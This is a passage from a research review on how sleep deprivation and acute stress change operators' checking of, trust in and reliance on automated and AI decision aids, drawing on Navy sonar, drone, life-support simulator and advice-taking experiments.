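Lack of sleep makes checking an aid's advice feel like harder work. Unlike a tight deadline, it doesn't take away the time to check, so a tired operator can still choose whether to do it. In the experiments closest to military work, tired people checked about as carefully as rested people or more so, and nobody has clearly shown that they accepted more of the aid's errors. They did respond more slowly on side tasks, their trust fell, and they judged their own accuracy less well. These experiments are few and small, however, and sleep-deprived people relied more on advice in a task where they had no way to check it.

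### Four ways to make people tired

Laboratory studies usually keep people awake for a whole night. Kayser, Puig and Estepp (2022) say in *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* that this method is popular because it is quick, since one night is enough to produce large effects. Outside the laboratory, a run of short nights is more common than a night with no sleep. The bridge team of the USS John S. McCain, for example, had slept, but not enough.

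Several short nights can impair performance as much as one or two days awake, but people notice the impairment less. According to Kayser and colleagues, people who sleep four or six hours a night say they feel sleepier at first and then report little further change, while their test results keep getting worse. A crew some weeks into a patrol may therefore sincerely report feeling fine. Volunteers who have just sat up all night know they are tired, so a trial that uses them does not reproduce this misjudgement. One good night can restore performance after a sleepless one, but recovery from a run of short nights takes several nights, so testers who want to compare the same people tired and rested need to leave a longer gap after short nights.

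A small pilot experiment suggests that fatigue can also interfere with learning. In *Strategy Development Pilot Study of Sleep-Restricted Operators Using Small Satellites with Displays*, Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues (2018) had eight people steer two small satellites around simulated debris on a laboratory floor, once after three nights with nine hours in bed and once after three nights with about four. In the second session, the people who were now short of sleep lasted 56 seconds on average before a collision or other failure ended the run, while those who were now rested lasted 43 seconds. The tired people probably did better because they had worked out a strategy while rested in the first session. Eight people are too few to settle this, but training operators on a new aid while they are tired could affect their results in later sessions, even after they have caught up on sleep.

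A third method uses the body's daily rhythm by testing people before dawn, without keeping them up all night. The time of day also changes the effect of sleep loss. Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, cite a meta-analysis in which sleep loss harmed performance about three times as much during the body's night as during its day. Volunteers who stay up all night and take the test at two in the afternoon therefore poorly represent a crew at four in the morning.

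The remaining method is long, dull work, which can make well-rested people drowsy at midday. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, distinguish passive fatigue, caused by too little stimulation, from active fatigue, caused by sustained mental effort. Watching a machine that rarely needs intervention tends to produce passive fatigue. Military survival courses also cause severe sleep loss, but they combine it with hunger and fear.

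### Checking that people are tired, and from what

The standard performance check is the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person presses a button whenever a signal appears at an unpredictable moment. Testers record the average reaction time and count lapses, usually defined as responses slower than half a second. Small changes in the average can matter. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021) use a slowing of 15 milliseconds as a yardstick, which is about what 0.5 grams of alcohol per litre of blood produces. The test does not identify the cause of a lapse, and Kayser and colleagues warn that boredom and mind-wandering cause lapses too.

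Rating scales are quicker. The Karolinska scale runs from 1, "extremely alert", to 9, for someone fighting sleep with great effort. It works reasonably well after a single night awake but less well after several short nights, for the reason given above.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a US Navy experiment on sonar search in which participants wore wristbands that recorded movement to show whether they slept. The researchers fed the wristband data into a model called SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue and Task Effectiveness), which combines hours awake, accumulated sleep debt, time of day, grogginess after waking and other factors into an alertness score from 0 to 100. A score below 70 indicates a high risk of fatigue-related mistakes.

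This score is predicted from sleep history and the time of day. Two sailors who slept the same hours will get similar scores even if one copes well with a night awake and the other is nodding off. The wristband can confirm that people went without sleep, but testers also need a performance test or a rating to show that the lack of sleep affected them.

Naps and stimulants can invalidate a sleep-deprivation trial. Smith and colleagues told participants that using caffeine, nicotine or alcohol would make their data unusable, gave them a breathalyser test in the evening and watched them by webcam during the task. They still excluded five of their 41 participants because they could not confirm that those five had stayed awake throughout.

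Banning coffee makes the effect of lost sleep easier to isolate, but it makes the trial less like a real night watch, where operators drink coffee because they are tired. A tester who wants to know how operators perform in practice could let them drink as much coffee as they normally would and record the amount.

### A wrong diagnosis after twenty hours awake

The most direct evidence on sleep loss and the acceptance of an aid's errors comes from an experiment in Berlin, in which 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. The system ran by itself until a part such as a valve broke. An alarm then went off and the aid named the fault. Half of the students had to plan and carry out the repair themselves, while for the other half the aid carried it out once they confirmed the diagnosis.

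Students could check a diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. As secondary tasks, they recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked on an icon about twice a minute to confirm a communication link. During four hours of practice, they had learned to find faults without the aid, and the experimenters warned them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

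Each student worked from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. in one session and from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. in another, a week apart. Before the night session they had been awake for more than 20 hours. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and the aid was available in the middle three, where it correctly diagnosed 18 faults. Near the end of its last block in the second session, after 36 correct diagnoses in total, the aid gave a wrong one, the only error planted in the experiment. Half the students did the day session first, so 16 encountered the error at night and the other 16 by day.

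Seven of the 16 daytime students accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 at night. Judging by the click records, this may be because the night students checked more thoroughly. They opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and took 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6. Tiredness may have slowed them by three seconds, but slowness would not make them open more readings. Among the daytime students, the nine who caught the error had opened every reading they needed, while the seven who accepted it had opened 61.5% on average. Those seven had also been checking less and less as the session went on.

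The students were measurably tired. Their average reaction time on the vigilance test rose from 293 to 309 milliseconds, and their average sleepiness rating rose from 2.4 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Yet they diagnosed faults as accurately at night as by day.

The students did, however, rate the night session as more effortful, and their responses to the communication icon slowed as it went on. When the experimenters withdrew the aid for the last block, students who had used the more automated version took longer to identify faults at night than by day. Hockey's theory of compensatory control predicts this pattern. An aid can therefore hide an operator's fatigue until the aid fails and the tired operator has to do the whole job.

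Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a probability of about 4% for a split at least as lopsided as seven against one if the time of day made no difference. If one more student had accepted the error at night, the probability would have been about 11%. The finding is more credible than these figures suggest because the students' checking, which the researchers measured over many faults, changed in the same direction. But each student faced only one planted error, so the result shows how people react the first time an aid fails them, not how they react when it fails repeatedly in one night.

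The warning probably mattered too, because it made checking part of the students' main task. An operator whose commander wants the queue cleared by dawn may put speed ahead of checking.

The students also had plenty of time, since faults arrived about once every seven minutes and checking one took about 20 seconds. The researchers suggest that the students may have done more checking partly to stay awake, and that the effect may be limited to light workloads.

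### Five in the morning without a night awake

Clegg and colleagues used the same simulator to find out whether the early hour alone would make people more careful. They tested 49 students, some at 5 a.m. and the others at 5 p.m., and kept no one up overnight.

Before the aid's first failure, the early group looked at oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the afternoon group did. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, the early group took more steps to check it than they had for a correct one. The afternoon group checked the wrong diagnosis no more thoroughly than the right one. So far, these results agree with Berlin.

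The extra checking did not help, however. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, students ordered the correct repair in only 17% of their attempts on average, with no significant difference between morning and afternoon. That was considerably worse than the 66% they achieved in the next block, when they had no aid. When the aid was right, they ordered the correct repair 89% of the time.

Training may explain why being careful did not help the early risers as it helped the Berlin students. Clegg's students had learned the simulator from a slide presentation in 30 to 40 minutes. A person can open every relevant gauge and still accept a wrong diagnosis if they do not know which reading contradicts it. Accuracy was also so low in both groups that the time of day could hardly have made it worse. A trial of a military aid could have the same problem if its participants have not yet learned to do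 the job without the aid.

In a second task, 47 of the students handled steering, fuel, radio messages and warning lights on one screen. They did as well at 5 a.m. as at 5 p.m. on nearly everything, but they noticed only 64% of the red warning lights, compared with 85% in the afternoon. This gap appeared only when the steering was hardest. Participants in earlier research had rated watching the lights as boring and unimportant. On a warship, the equivalent might be a fault light on a sensor that feeds the aid, which operators could easily treat as a side task even though the aid depends on the sensor.

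Clegg and colleagues concluded that the early hour was a weaker stressor than they had expected. They report no measure of sleepiness, so it is hard to know how weak it was. The experiment also did not fully separate the effect of the hour from the effect of lost sleep, because people who reach a laboratory by 5 a.m. have probably slept less than usual.

### Twenty-four hours of sonar images

Smith and colleagues, most of them at the Naval Health Research Center in San Diego, used a task much closer to real military work. Their 36 remaining participants were active-duty service members formally trained to find threats on the seabed. They scrolled through sonar images, marked suspicious objects, classified each one and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The aid drew a dashed circle around objects that might be the main type of target, and the participant accepted or rejected each circle.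 The aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects at rates that matched systems in service, but the Navy keeps those rates secret.

Everyone searched four times, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. They had the aid in every session except one of the first two, which served as a rested comparison. The rested column below covers both of the first two sessions for modelled alertness and sleepiness ratings, but only the one with the aid for all other results.

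| | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled alertness (0–100) | 83 and 87 | 69 | 58 |
| Self-rated sleepiness (1–9) | 4.0 and 4.1 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| Main targets found | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Misuse rate | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Disuse rate | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Trust in the aid (1–7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
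| Minutes to finish | 103 | 84 | 73 |

By the second morning the operators were close to the top of the sleepiness scale but still found as many targets as before. They also accepted and rejected the aid's circles in much the same proportions.

The evidence of no change across the sessions is stronger for the rate of disuse than for the rate of misuse. Smith and colleagues calculated how well the data fitted a change compared with no change. For disuse, the data favoured no change by nearly ten to one. For misuse, the ratio was almost exactly one to one, so the experiment leaves open whether the rate changed, although Smith and colleagues write that it did not differ.

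Trust fell while reliance stayed roughly level, so a questionnaire alone would have misled a tester about reliance. The aid's errors, rather than lost sleep, may have caused the drop in trust. By the second morning, the operators were working through their third set of images, and the aid kept circling harmless objects.

The operators also became worse at knowing when they were wrong. This was measured with a score that is roughly the chance that an operator was more confident about a randomly chosen correct detection than about a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 would mean that confidence was no guide to accuracy. The score fell from 0.75 to 0.70, mainly because operators became surer of their false alarms, whose average confidence rating rose from 2.1 to 2.5. The change is modest, but in real missions the Navy uses these ratings to help decide what to send to investigate or destroy an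 object. Tired operators could therefore find just as many threats but still cause the Navy to send people after more harmless objects.

We cannot tell from this experiment whether the aid protected the operators from fatigue, because nobody searched without it while tired. Rested operators found 79.4% of the main targets with the aid and 78.7% without it, so it gave them little help even before they were tired. In an earlier study by the same group, operators who stayed awake for about as long also kept up their performance without any aid. Smith and colleagues therefore think that expertise and practice are more likely to explain why the tired operators performed well.

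Practice may also have hidden any harm from lost sleep, because participants were all in their fourth session when they were most tired. If practice cut the misuse rate by five percentage points and fatigue raised it by five, the table would show no change.

The two daytime sessions suggest that operators improved with practice. Those working without the aid took 105 minutes if it was their first session and 73 if it was their second, although the alertness model rated them as well rested both times. Among operators using the aid for the first time, the misuse rate was 31% in the first session and 23% in the second. These were different people, and the difference in misuse was too uncertain to be strong evidence, but 23% is already close to the 21% and 23% in the later sessions, when operators were tired. Much of the apparent fall in misuse may therefore be due to inexperience in the first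 session.

Testing some operators without the aid while they were tired, and varying the order of tired and rested sessions, would deal with both problems. Smith and colleagues could not do this because the operators were available only during a short training period.

### When people cannot check the advice

The Berlin students could look up the evidence behind each diagnosis. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016) gave people advice they could not check, and sleep loss had the opposite effect.

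The 96 students estimated flight distances between European cities, saw somebody else's estimate and then gave a final answer. Of these, 46 had been awake for 24 hours and 50 had slept normally. The advice supposedly came from two earlier participants, one ranked 7th out of 100 for accuracy and the other 52nd. The better adviser's estimates were off by 16% on average and the mediocre adviser's by 55%.

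The sleepless students moved 43% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's, compared with 34% for the rested students.

| Distance moved towards the advice | Rested | Awake for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser ranked 7th | 47% | 53% |
| Adviser ranked 52nd | 22% | 34% |

The increase was clear only for the mediocre adviser, as the small increase for the good adviser was not statistically significant. Lost sleep therefore seems to have made people somewhat less selective about whose advice they followed, although they still gave the better adviser much more weight.

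Some of this may be noise because the measure, like the one in the tumour-cell experiment, ignores direction. The sleepless students were also not clearly wrong to follow the mediocre adviser. Their own first estimates were off by 52%, so the adviser was about as accurate as they were, and the average of two independent guesses is often more accurate than either one.

The advisers were also people rather than software. But the situation resembles that of an operator whose aid gives a threat score without the sensor data behind it. When tired, such an operator cannot check the score more carefully and can only decide how much to trust it. Feeling less sure of themselves may lead them to trust it more.

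Tired people also seem to skip steps that nobody has told them are important. *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue* (Engle-Friedman, Mathew and colleagues, 2018) compared 20 students who had stayed up all night with 19 who had slept at home. The sleepless students were more likely to skip a task's instructions, and they rated a reading task as harder. One would expect both results if fatigue makes people save effort, and they give some reason to suspect that the Berlin students would have checked less without the warning.

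### Sleepiness from watching a machine

An aid that automates most of a task can make its operator drowsy. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Flynn-Evans and colleagues put 59 people through three driving-simulator experiments. Everyone spent about 48 minutes driving and 48 minutes supervising a self-driving car with their hands on the wheel. Nobody had to stay up beforehand, but they were sleeping only about six hours a night at home.

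Supervising made people sleepier than driving did in all three experiments. Electrodes recorded slow rolling eye movements, a sign of drifting towards sleep. In the first experiment, these averaged 14.5 per session when people supervised and 5.0 when they drove. In the second, a replication, the averages were 6.9 and 0.8. People had more than twice as many lapses on the vigilance test after supervising as after driving. In the third experiment, in which people listened to music of their choice, supervising still increased the rolling eye movements but not the lapses.

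NASA states in a public summary of the research that these effects were stronger the more sleep-deprived a person was. The published results only partly support this, because in just one of the three experiments did people who slept less have significantly more rolling eye movements while supervising. Whether or not NASA's claim holds, the basic finding is that people with ordinary sleep habits began to nod off on an ordinary day when a machine took over the active part of the job.

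The car never asked anyone to take over, so this research shows what happens to alertness but not to reliance. The closest evidence on reliance comes from a simulation run with the US Air Force Research Laboratory and reported in *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019). The 131 students supervised four drones for two hours, with only about two tasks a minute. In the harder task, the aid marked tanks in an image as enemies and recommended whether to authorise a strike. Students had 20 seconds to confirm the recommendation or choose the opposite. The aid was right 60% of the time for one group and 86.7% for the other.

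Wohleber and colleagues found that agreement with the aid on the harder task fell over the two-hour session, and so did accuracy, especially when the aid was unreliable. If tired people save effort, agreement should have risen instead. Another theory, that people over-rely on automation mainly when they are overloaded, made no strong prediction about change over time.

The experiment measured dependence only as agreement, which mixes misuse with disuse. The two formulas given earlier for agreement and correct decisions allow a partial separation. Adding them together cancels out the misuse rate:

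- agreement + correct decisions = 2*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the aid's recommendations that are right and *d* is the disuse rate. If *p* stays the same while agreement and accuracy both fall, *d* must have risen. The students were therefore rejecting more good advice by the end, unless the fall came from items they left unanswered. Subtracting one formula from the other gives:

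- correct decisions − agreement = (1 − *p*)(1 − 2*m*)

The misuse rate, *m*, thus rose if accuracy fell further than agreement did, and fell if agreement dropped further.

Both figures may have fallen because students were learning how often the aid was wrong. This seems a more natural explanation than bored students clicking at random without looking, which would also lower both figures. Random clicking pulls agreement towards 50%, so agreement should have fallen most where it had been highest, presumably with the better aid. But Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016) found that reliance fell less when the aid was reliable, in *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, an earlier report of the same experiment. As in the sonar experiment, fatigue and experience increased together, and the results do not show how much each contributed.

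Passive fatigue is hard to reproduce in a military trial because it requires long stretches in which nothing happens. Each set of sonar images in the Navy experiment contained ten targets, although real operators often search a whole set without finding one. Trial time is expensive, so testers want to score many decisions per hour, but a scenario busy enough to provide them may keep people more alert than a real watch would.

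### What lost sleep spares and what it harms

Most of the tasks described so far may be the kind that a night without sleep harms least. In their review *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000), Harrison and Horne argued that sleep-deprived people do worse on the dull tasks popular in sleep laboratories because the tasks are dull. After a short period without sleep, people still do well on complex tasks with clear rules and one right answer, apparently because they find them interesting and try harder. They make worse decisions when they have to deal with the unexpected, revise a plan, think of something new, ignore distractions or communicate well.

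Finding the fault in the Berlin simulator had clear rules and one right answer. A student opened the relevant readings and compared them with the diagnosis. Searching sonar images for known shapes is less of a puzzle, but it also has fixed criteria, and the operators had trained for it. Both groups kept up their main task, as Harrison and Horne's account would lead us to expect. The account also fits with why students missed the red warning lights at 5 a.m., since watching for them was dull and the steering competed for attention.

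Kayser and colleagues report similar evidence from simpler laboratory tasks. People who had gone without sleep were slower and made more mistakes when switching rapidly between two tasks. The review also cites evidence that lost sleep makes people worse at detecting and correcting their own errors.

Using a decision aid in combat often involves this kind of revision. Suppose that at three in the morning an operator accepts the aid's "hostile" label for a contact. Two minutes later, someone mentions on the radio that a friendly aircraft is returning on the same bearing. The operator now has to notice that message among others, connect it with the earlier decision, reconsider it and tell the team. None of the experiments on tired people described here required this. In each, the evidence against a wrong recommendation was available when the recommendation arrived, and the operator worked alone.

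Testers could add the missing step to a trial by making some recommendations reasonable at first and then sending operators information that overturns them. They would record whether operators in tired and rested teams withdrew their acceptance, and how long they took. The late change of priorities in the Tomahawk experiment could serve as a model.

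## How is acute stress induced, and how does it change reliance?

Nobody has yet shown that acute stress makes operators accept more of an aid's errors, mainly because experimenters, despite having several established ways to make people anxious, have rarely given anxious people a decision aid. In the two experiments that come closest, people followed an AI's advice about as often under stress as without it, although their trust in the AI changed. Neither experiment reported a misuse rate.

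### Five ways to cause acute stress

| Procedure | Kind of threat | When it can run | How long the response lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trier Social Stress Test | Doing badly in front of judges | Before the decisions | Heart rate settles within minutes, cortisol within about an hour |
| Cold pressor | Pain from ice water | Before the decisions | The pain soon fades, but cortisol takes longer to settle |
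| Loud noise | Irritation and distraction, with little danger | During the decisions | As long as the noise, unless people get used to it |
| Threat of electric shock | Pain at an uncertain moment | During the decisions | As long as a shock remains possible |
| Painful projectiles | Pain from return fire | During a shooting drill | As long as the opponent can shoot |

The Trier test is a mock job interview followed by mental arithmetic. *Fast and slow gene expression changes in blood following acute social stress* describes a version in which people get three minutes to prepare a five-minute speech about themselves. Two judges keep blank faces and pretend to take notes while a camera points at the speaker. Anyone who falls silent for 15 seconds is told there is still time left. Participants then spend five minutes counting backwards from 2,322 in steps of 13, starting again after every mistake.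 People in a control group typically do an easier version without judges, such as talking about their hobbies and counting upwards in fifteens.

The Trier social stress test produces strong hormonal and heart responses in 70–80% of people, according to *Randomized controlled evaluation of the psychophysiological effects of social support stress management*. It also requires a room and a panel of trained judges for each participant. To reduce these requirements, Sablottny and Tuschen-Caffier (2025), in *Implementing a single‐person virtual Trier social stress test via zoom*, tried a video-call version with recorded judges on 41 people. A similar version might suit a military unit that cannot send its operators to a laboratory.

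The main weakness of the Trier test in a trial of a decision aid is that the threat has passed by the time the aid makes its first recommendation. Participants are still stressed, but they are doing a safe task. On a warship under attack, the threat continues while the operator decides, and a mistake can make it worse.

In the cold pressor test, people hold one hand in water at 0–3 °C for one to three minutes, while a control group uses warm water (*Stress and long-term memory retrieval*). In a variant, the experimenter also films them, which adds some of the Trier test's social threat. Cold water narrows the blood vessels whether or not a person is afraid, so a change in blood pressure is weak evidence of stress here too.

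Experimenters can play noise for hours while people work, but it may make the task harder without frightening anyone. The noise is then a stressor that does not cause acute stress.

Experimenters can also use the threat of shock during the task, switching it on and off between decisions. In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, civilians and police recruits saw an opponent draw either a gun or a phone, and were told to shoot only if it was a gun. They faced two opponents and knew that a wrong or badly timed response would bring a shock with only one of them. Each person therefore made decisions with and without the threat within minutes of each other, which removes many of the differences that arise between separate sessions.

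In some shooting drills, the opponent fires back with soap-filled cartridges or plastic pellets, which sting through clothing. This threat closely resembles the one a soldier or police officer faces in a gunfight, but it would be odd in a trial where operators sit at a console. Heart rate is also an unreliable sign of fear in these drills, because running and shooting raise it even in people who are not afraid.

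### Why cortisol peaks late

A threat affects the body by a fast route and a slow one. Nerves signal the heart directly and the adrenal glands release adrenaline, so the heart speeds up within seconds and slows again within minutes of the threat ending. Cortisol takes longer because one hormone has to trigger the next. The hypothalamus, in the brain, signals the pituitary gland, which releases a hormone that travels through the blood to the adrenal glands and makes them produce cortisol. Some of the cortisol then passes into the saliva, where experimenters usually measure it.

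Estimates of how long cortisol takes to peak vary. It peaked about 15 minutes after the Trier test in *A Haplotype Associated with Enhanced Mineralocorticoid Receptor Expression Facilitates the Stress-Induced Shift*, but *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical peak of 30 to 60 minutes after a stressful event. The estimates may differ partly because some count from the start of the stressor and others from its end. The Trier test's preparation period also varies, from three minutes in some tests to ten in *Stress Effects on Mood, HPA Axis, and Autonomic Response*.

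In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, Doroc, Yadav and Murawski tracked several of these responses during a long task. Their 42 participants, mostly university students, took the 15-minute Trier test in one session and a control version in another, and then solved 72 problems over about an hour. Cortisol was higher in the stress session 25, 45 and 65 minutes after the test began. Mood was worse at 15 and 25 minutes but had recovered by 45. Pupils, which widen when a person is aroused, were larger only during the first 12 problems.

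The timing of the decisions therefore determines what kind of stress is studied in a trial. Operators who use the aid for five minutes immediately after the Trier test will feel stressed, but their cortisol may not have peaked yet. If they start half an hour later, after a briefing and some practice, their cortisol may still be high when they no longer feel stressed. After a two-hour briefing, both responses will probably have gone. Testers can avoid this problem by teaching the task before the stressor and spreading planted errors evenly over the session.

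Cortisol falls steeply through the morning, so researchers often test in the afternoon, when it is more stable. People may also arrive nervous about the experiment, which makes a single sample a poor baseline. Doroc and colleagues averaged two samples taken before the stressor.

Cortisol tests and questionnaires can identify different people as stressed. Only 27 of the 41 participants whose cortisol Doroc and colleagues analysed met their definition of a cortisol response, and the size of that response had almost no correlation with how bad people felt (0.08). According to a review cited in *Coping with Stress in Athletes*, only about a quarter of Trier studies found a significant correlation between cortisol and felt stress. Testers who use only a questionnaire or only saliva may therefore miss people whom the other measure would identify as stressed.

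Heart rate gives an immediate reading, but it also rises with movement and effort. Heart rate variability, a more refined measure based on small differences in the time between beats, needs a longer recording. Biggs, Jensen and Kelly (2024) warn in *Heart rate of fire* that use-of-force scenarios allow only very short recordings and that training organisations did not design their existing scenarios for this kind of monitoring.

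### Soldiers in a shock belt

Even a painful stressor can produce little acute stress. Cantelon and colleagues had 79 US soldiers decide whether to shoot virtual figures whose camouflage mixed friendly and enemy patterns. Each soldier wore a torso belt in two morning sessions. Errors triggered an electric shock in one session and a harmless vibration in the other. The soldiers had first tried increasingly strong shocks until they no longer wanted to go higher, and the experimenters generally used the level below their maximum.

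Among the 52 soldiers with usable recordings, heart rate during the shooting task averaged 89.8 beats per minute with shocks and 83.3 with vibrations. Nearly three beats of this gap were already present at rest before the task. Anxiety averaged 33 after the shock session and 32 after the vibration session, on a scale from 20 to 80. Cortisol did not differ between sessions. It fell during both, as it normally does in the morning, but this daily rhythm cannot explain why it was no higher with shocks than with vibrations.

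Cantelon and colleagues suggest that the soldiers could partly predict the shocks, because the shocks came only after errors. A soldier who was sure of an answer had little reason to fear one. This predictability is a drawback of tying shocks to performance, although the link also makes the threat more like return fire after a mistake. Random shocks would be harder to predict, but operators could do nothing to avoid them.

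The soldiers told friend from enemy about equally well in both sessions. Under threat of shock, they decided slightly sooner and rated their confidence lower, at 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.8. They had no decision aid, but lower confidence could change how much they relied on one. In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, less confident people switched to the aid's wrong answers far more often. A threat might therefore increase misuse by making operators doubt their own judgement, even if it remains just as good, though nobody appears to have tested this.

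Experiments reviewed by Cantelon and colleagues found that people under threat of shock shot more readily, hitting more enemies but also more friends. In a trial of a decision aid, this tendency could look like a change in reliance. An operator who is readier to judge targets hostile will accept more wrong "hostile" labels and reject more wrong "friendly" ones. If the trial planted only wrong "hostile" labels, the misuse rate would rise even though the operator was no more inclined to follow the aid. Planting both kinds of error would let researchers distinguish a bias towards shooting from a bias towards following the aid.

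### An AI partner after the Trier test

Mollie McGuire and Miroslav Bernkopf of the Naval Postgraduate School ran the most direct test of acute stress and reliance, reported in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*. Their 80 participants, 75 of them on active duty, predicted which of three numbers came next in a sequence, saw an AI partner's choice and then gave a final answer. One of the two partners was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but participants were initially told that both were right about 90% of the time. Each person made 100 predictions, switching partners every ten.

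Half the participants first took the Trier test and half took a control version. Everyone earned 40 cents per correct answer, but only half knew about the money and saw their earnings on the screen. This made four groups, stressed or unstressed, each with or without a known incentive. Participants had practised with both partners before the stressor so that stress would not disrupt how they learned the task.

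The Trier test induced stress. Anxiety scores rose by an average of 9.7 points in the stress groups and did not change significantly in the other groups. In the last two saliva samples, cortisol was roughly 60–80% higher in the stress groups.

McGuire and Bernkopf predicted that stress would increase reliance, which they measured as the share of disagreements in which the participant switched to the partner's answer. Participants relied more on the better partner, but neither stress nor the incentive significantly affected reliance in the full sample.

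The researchers nevertheless concluded that motivation had a stronger effect than stress. Participants who knew about the money rated the better partner's reliability more accurately and trusted that partner more. Among the 63 men, the incentive also affected reliance. Stressed men who knew about the money relied on the better partner 27 percentage points more than on the worse one, compared with 10 points for stressed men who did not know. Without the incentive, stressed men relied on the better partner less than unstressed men did, contrary to the prediction.

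The results for men are interesting but weak. Each of the four groups had only about 15 men, and the researchers analysed men separately where their results differed from the full sample's. The 17 women were too few for a comparison. Among men without the incentive, the effect of stress had a *p*-value of 0.034, which would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The incentive's effect among stressed men was much larger and clearer.

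Another problem is that McGuire and Bernkopf treat reliance close to a partner's reliability as a sign of good judgement. Participants disagreed with their partners 56% of the time. If their errors were unrelated to the partners' errors and spread evenly over the wrong answers, participants would have been right only about half the time alone. On this rough estimate, when the two disagreed, the worse partner was right about 50% of the time and the participant about 33%. Participants who could not tell when their partner was right would therefore have done best by switching every time, even with the "unreliable" partner, but they switched in only 51–60% of cases.

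The experiment also provides little evidence about accepted errors or checking. The better partner gave each participant only about five wrong answers, and the researchers did not report how often people accepted them. Participants' final decisions took little more than a second on average, and they had nothing to consult except their memory of the sequence, so stress could hardly have made them skip a check. The sleepless students who estimated flight distances were in the same position.

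*The Effect of Stress on Reliance Decisions* (2019), a paper from the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, describes the reasoning and methods for the Naval Postgraduate School experiment before the results were in, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Trust changed, but reliance did not

Stress increased trust in the Naval Postgraduate School experiment but reduced it in the one recent experiment that also measured whether people took an AI's advice. Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, asked 36 people to read about a COVID-19 emergency and imagine themselves in it for three minutes. The emergency was mild, moderate or severe, with 12 people in each group. Participants then made choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to buy, and could change each choice after getting an AI's advice.

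Trust averaged 3.7 out of 7 in the high-stress group and 4.7 in the low-stress group. Acceptance of the AI's advice did not differ significantly between the groups, although Yang and colleagues had expected stressed people to accept it less often. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a large effect. When choosing supplies for a group, high-stress participants accepted 55% of the advice that contradicted their own choice, compared with 30% for low-stress participants, but even this gap could be due to chance.

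In interviews, six of the 12 high-stress participants said they were more inclined to consider the AI's advice when choosing for others, because they thought it knew better what most people need. None of the choices had a correct answer, so the study could not show whether participants would accept wrong advice.

It is unclear why trust rose in one experiment and fell in the other. The stressors, participants and tasks were all very different. Participants in the Naval Postgraduate School experiment also learned over many trials how well each partner performed, while Yang's participants had no such feedback. In both experiments, a trust questionnaire alone would have misled testers about reliance, as in the sonar experiment.

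*Explicit control of adaptive automation under different levels of environmental stress* (Sauer, Kao and colleagues, 2011) did find that noise changed how people used automation. Sixty people trained for four hours on a simulator related to the life-support simulator from the Berlin sleep experiment, then worked for another four hours, partly in noise and partly in quiet. They could choose how much of the job to automate. Some could change the level freely, others were prompted to consider a change, and the rest had to make a choice.

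Participants chose higher levels of automation in noise, which partly explains why the noise did not harm their work more. This fits Hockey's theory of compensatory control, since they protected the main task by changing how they did it. But as in the Tomahawk experiment, using automation more often does not necessarily mean accepting more of its errors. A person could automate the routine steps and use the time saved to check the diagnosis more carefully, which would count as more reliance but might lower the misuse rate.

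There is very little direct evidence on how acute stress changes reliance. Adya and Phillips-Wren reviewed the literature in *Stressed decision makers and use of decision aids* (2019) and identified critical gaps. Some later studies that appear to fill these gaps used a deadline as the stressor, including Monroe and Vangsness's *The Effects of Task Difficulty and Stress on Trust* (2022). In a student project at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, Jazmin Elek plans to test 24 people to see whether stressed drivers follow more of a navigation system's wrong instructions. This is almost exactly the question that needs answering, but the project has no results yet.

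Experiments without an aid give some idea of what to expect. Doroc and colleagues gave people 40 seconds per problem to judge whether any combination of eight items, each with a weight and a value, reached a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Among those whose cortisol responded, a one-standard-deviation increase in the response was associated with a 1.7-point drop in accuracy. The drop was 4.5 points on problems where people ran out of time and close to zero on the rest, but this comparison was not planned.

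A drop of that size would have little direct effect on misuse. In the model used earlier for deadlines, an unhurried operator who accepts 30% of recommendations unread and judges the rest with 80% accuracy has a misuse rate of 44%. If stress lowers that accuracy to 78.3%, the misuse rate rises only to about 45%. Stress would raise misuse far more if it made the operator accept more recommendations unread. An experiment without an aid cannot measure that effect.

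### Challenge and threat

The same stressor can help one person and harm another, depending on how each appraises it. Psychologists say that people see a demand as a challenge when they think they have the skill, time and help to meet it, and as a threat when they think they do not. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) states that challenge can sharpen attention and movement, while threat tends to impair working memory, recall and the organisation of a task as a whole.

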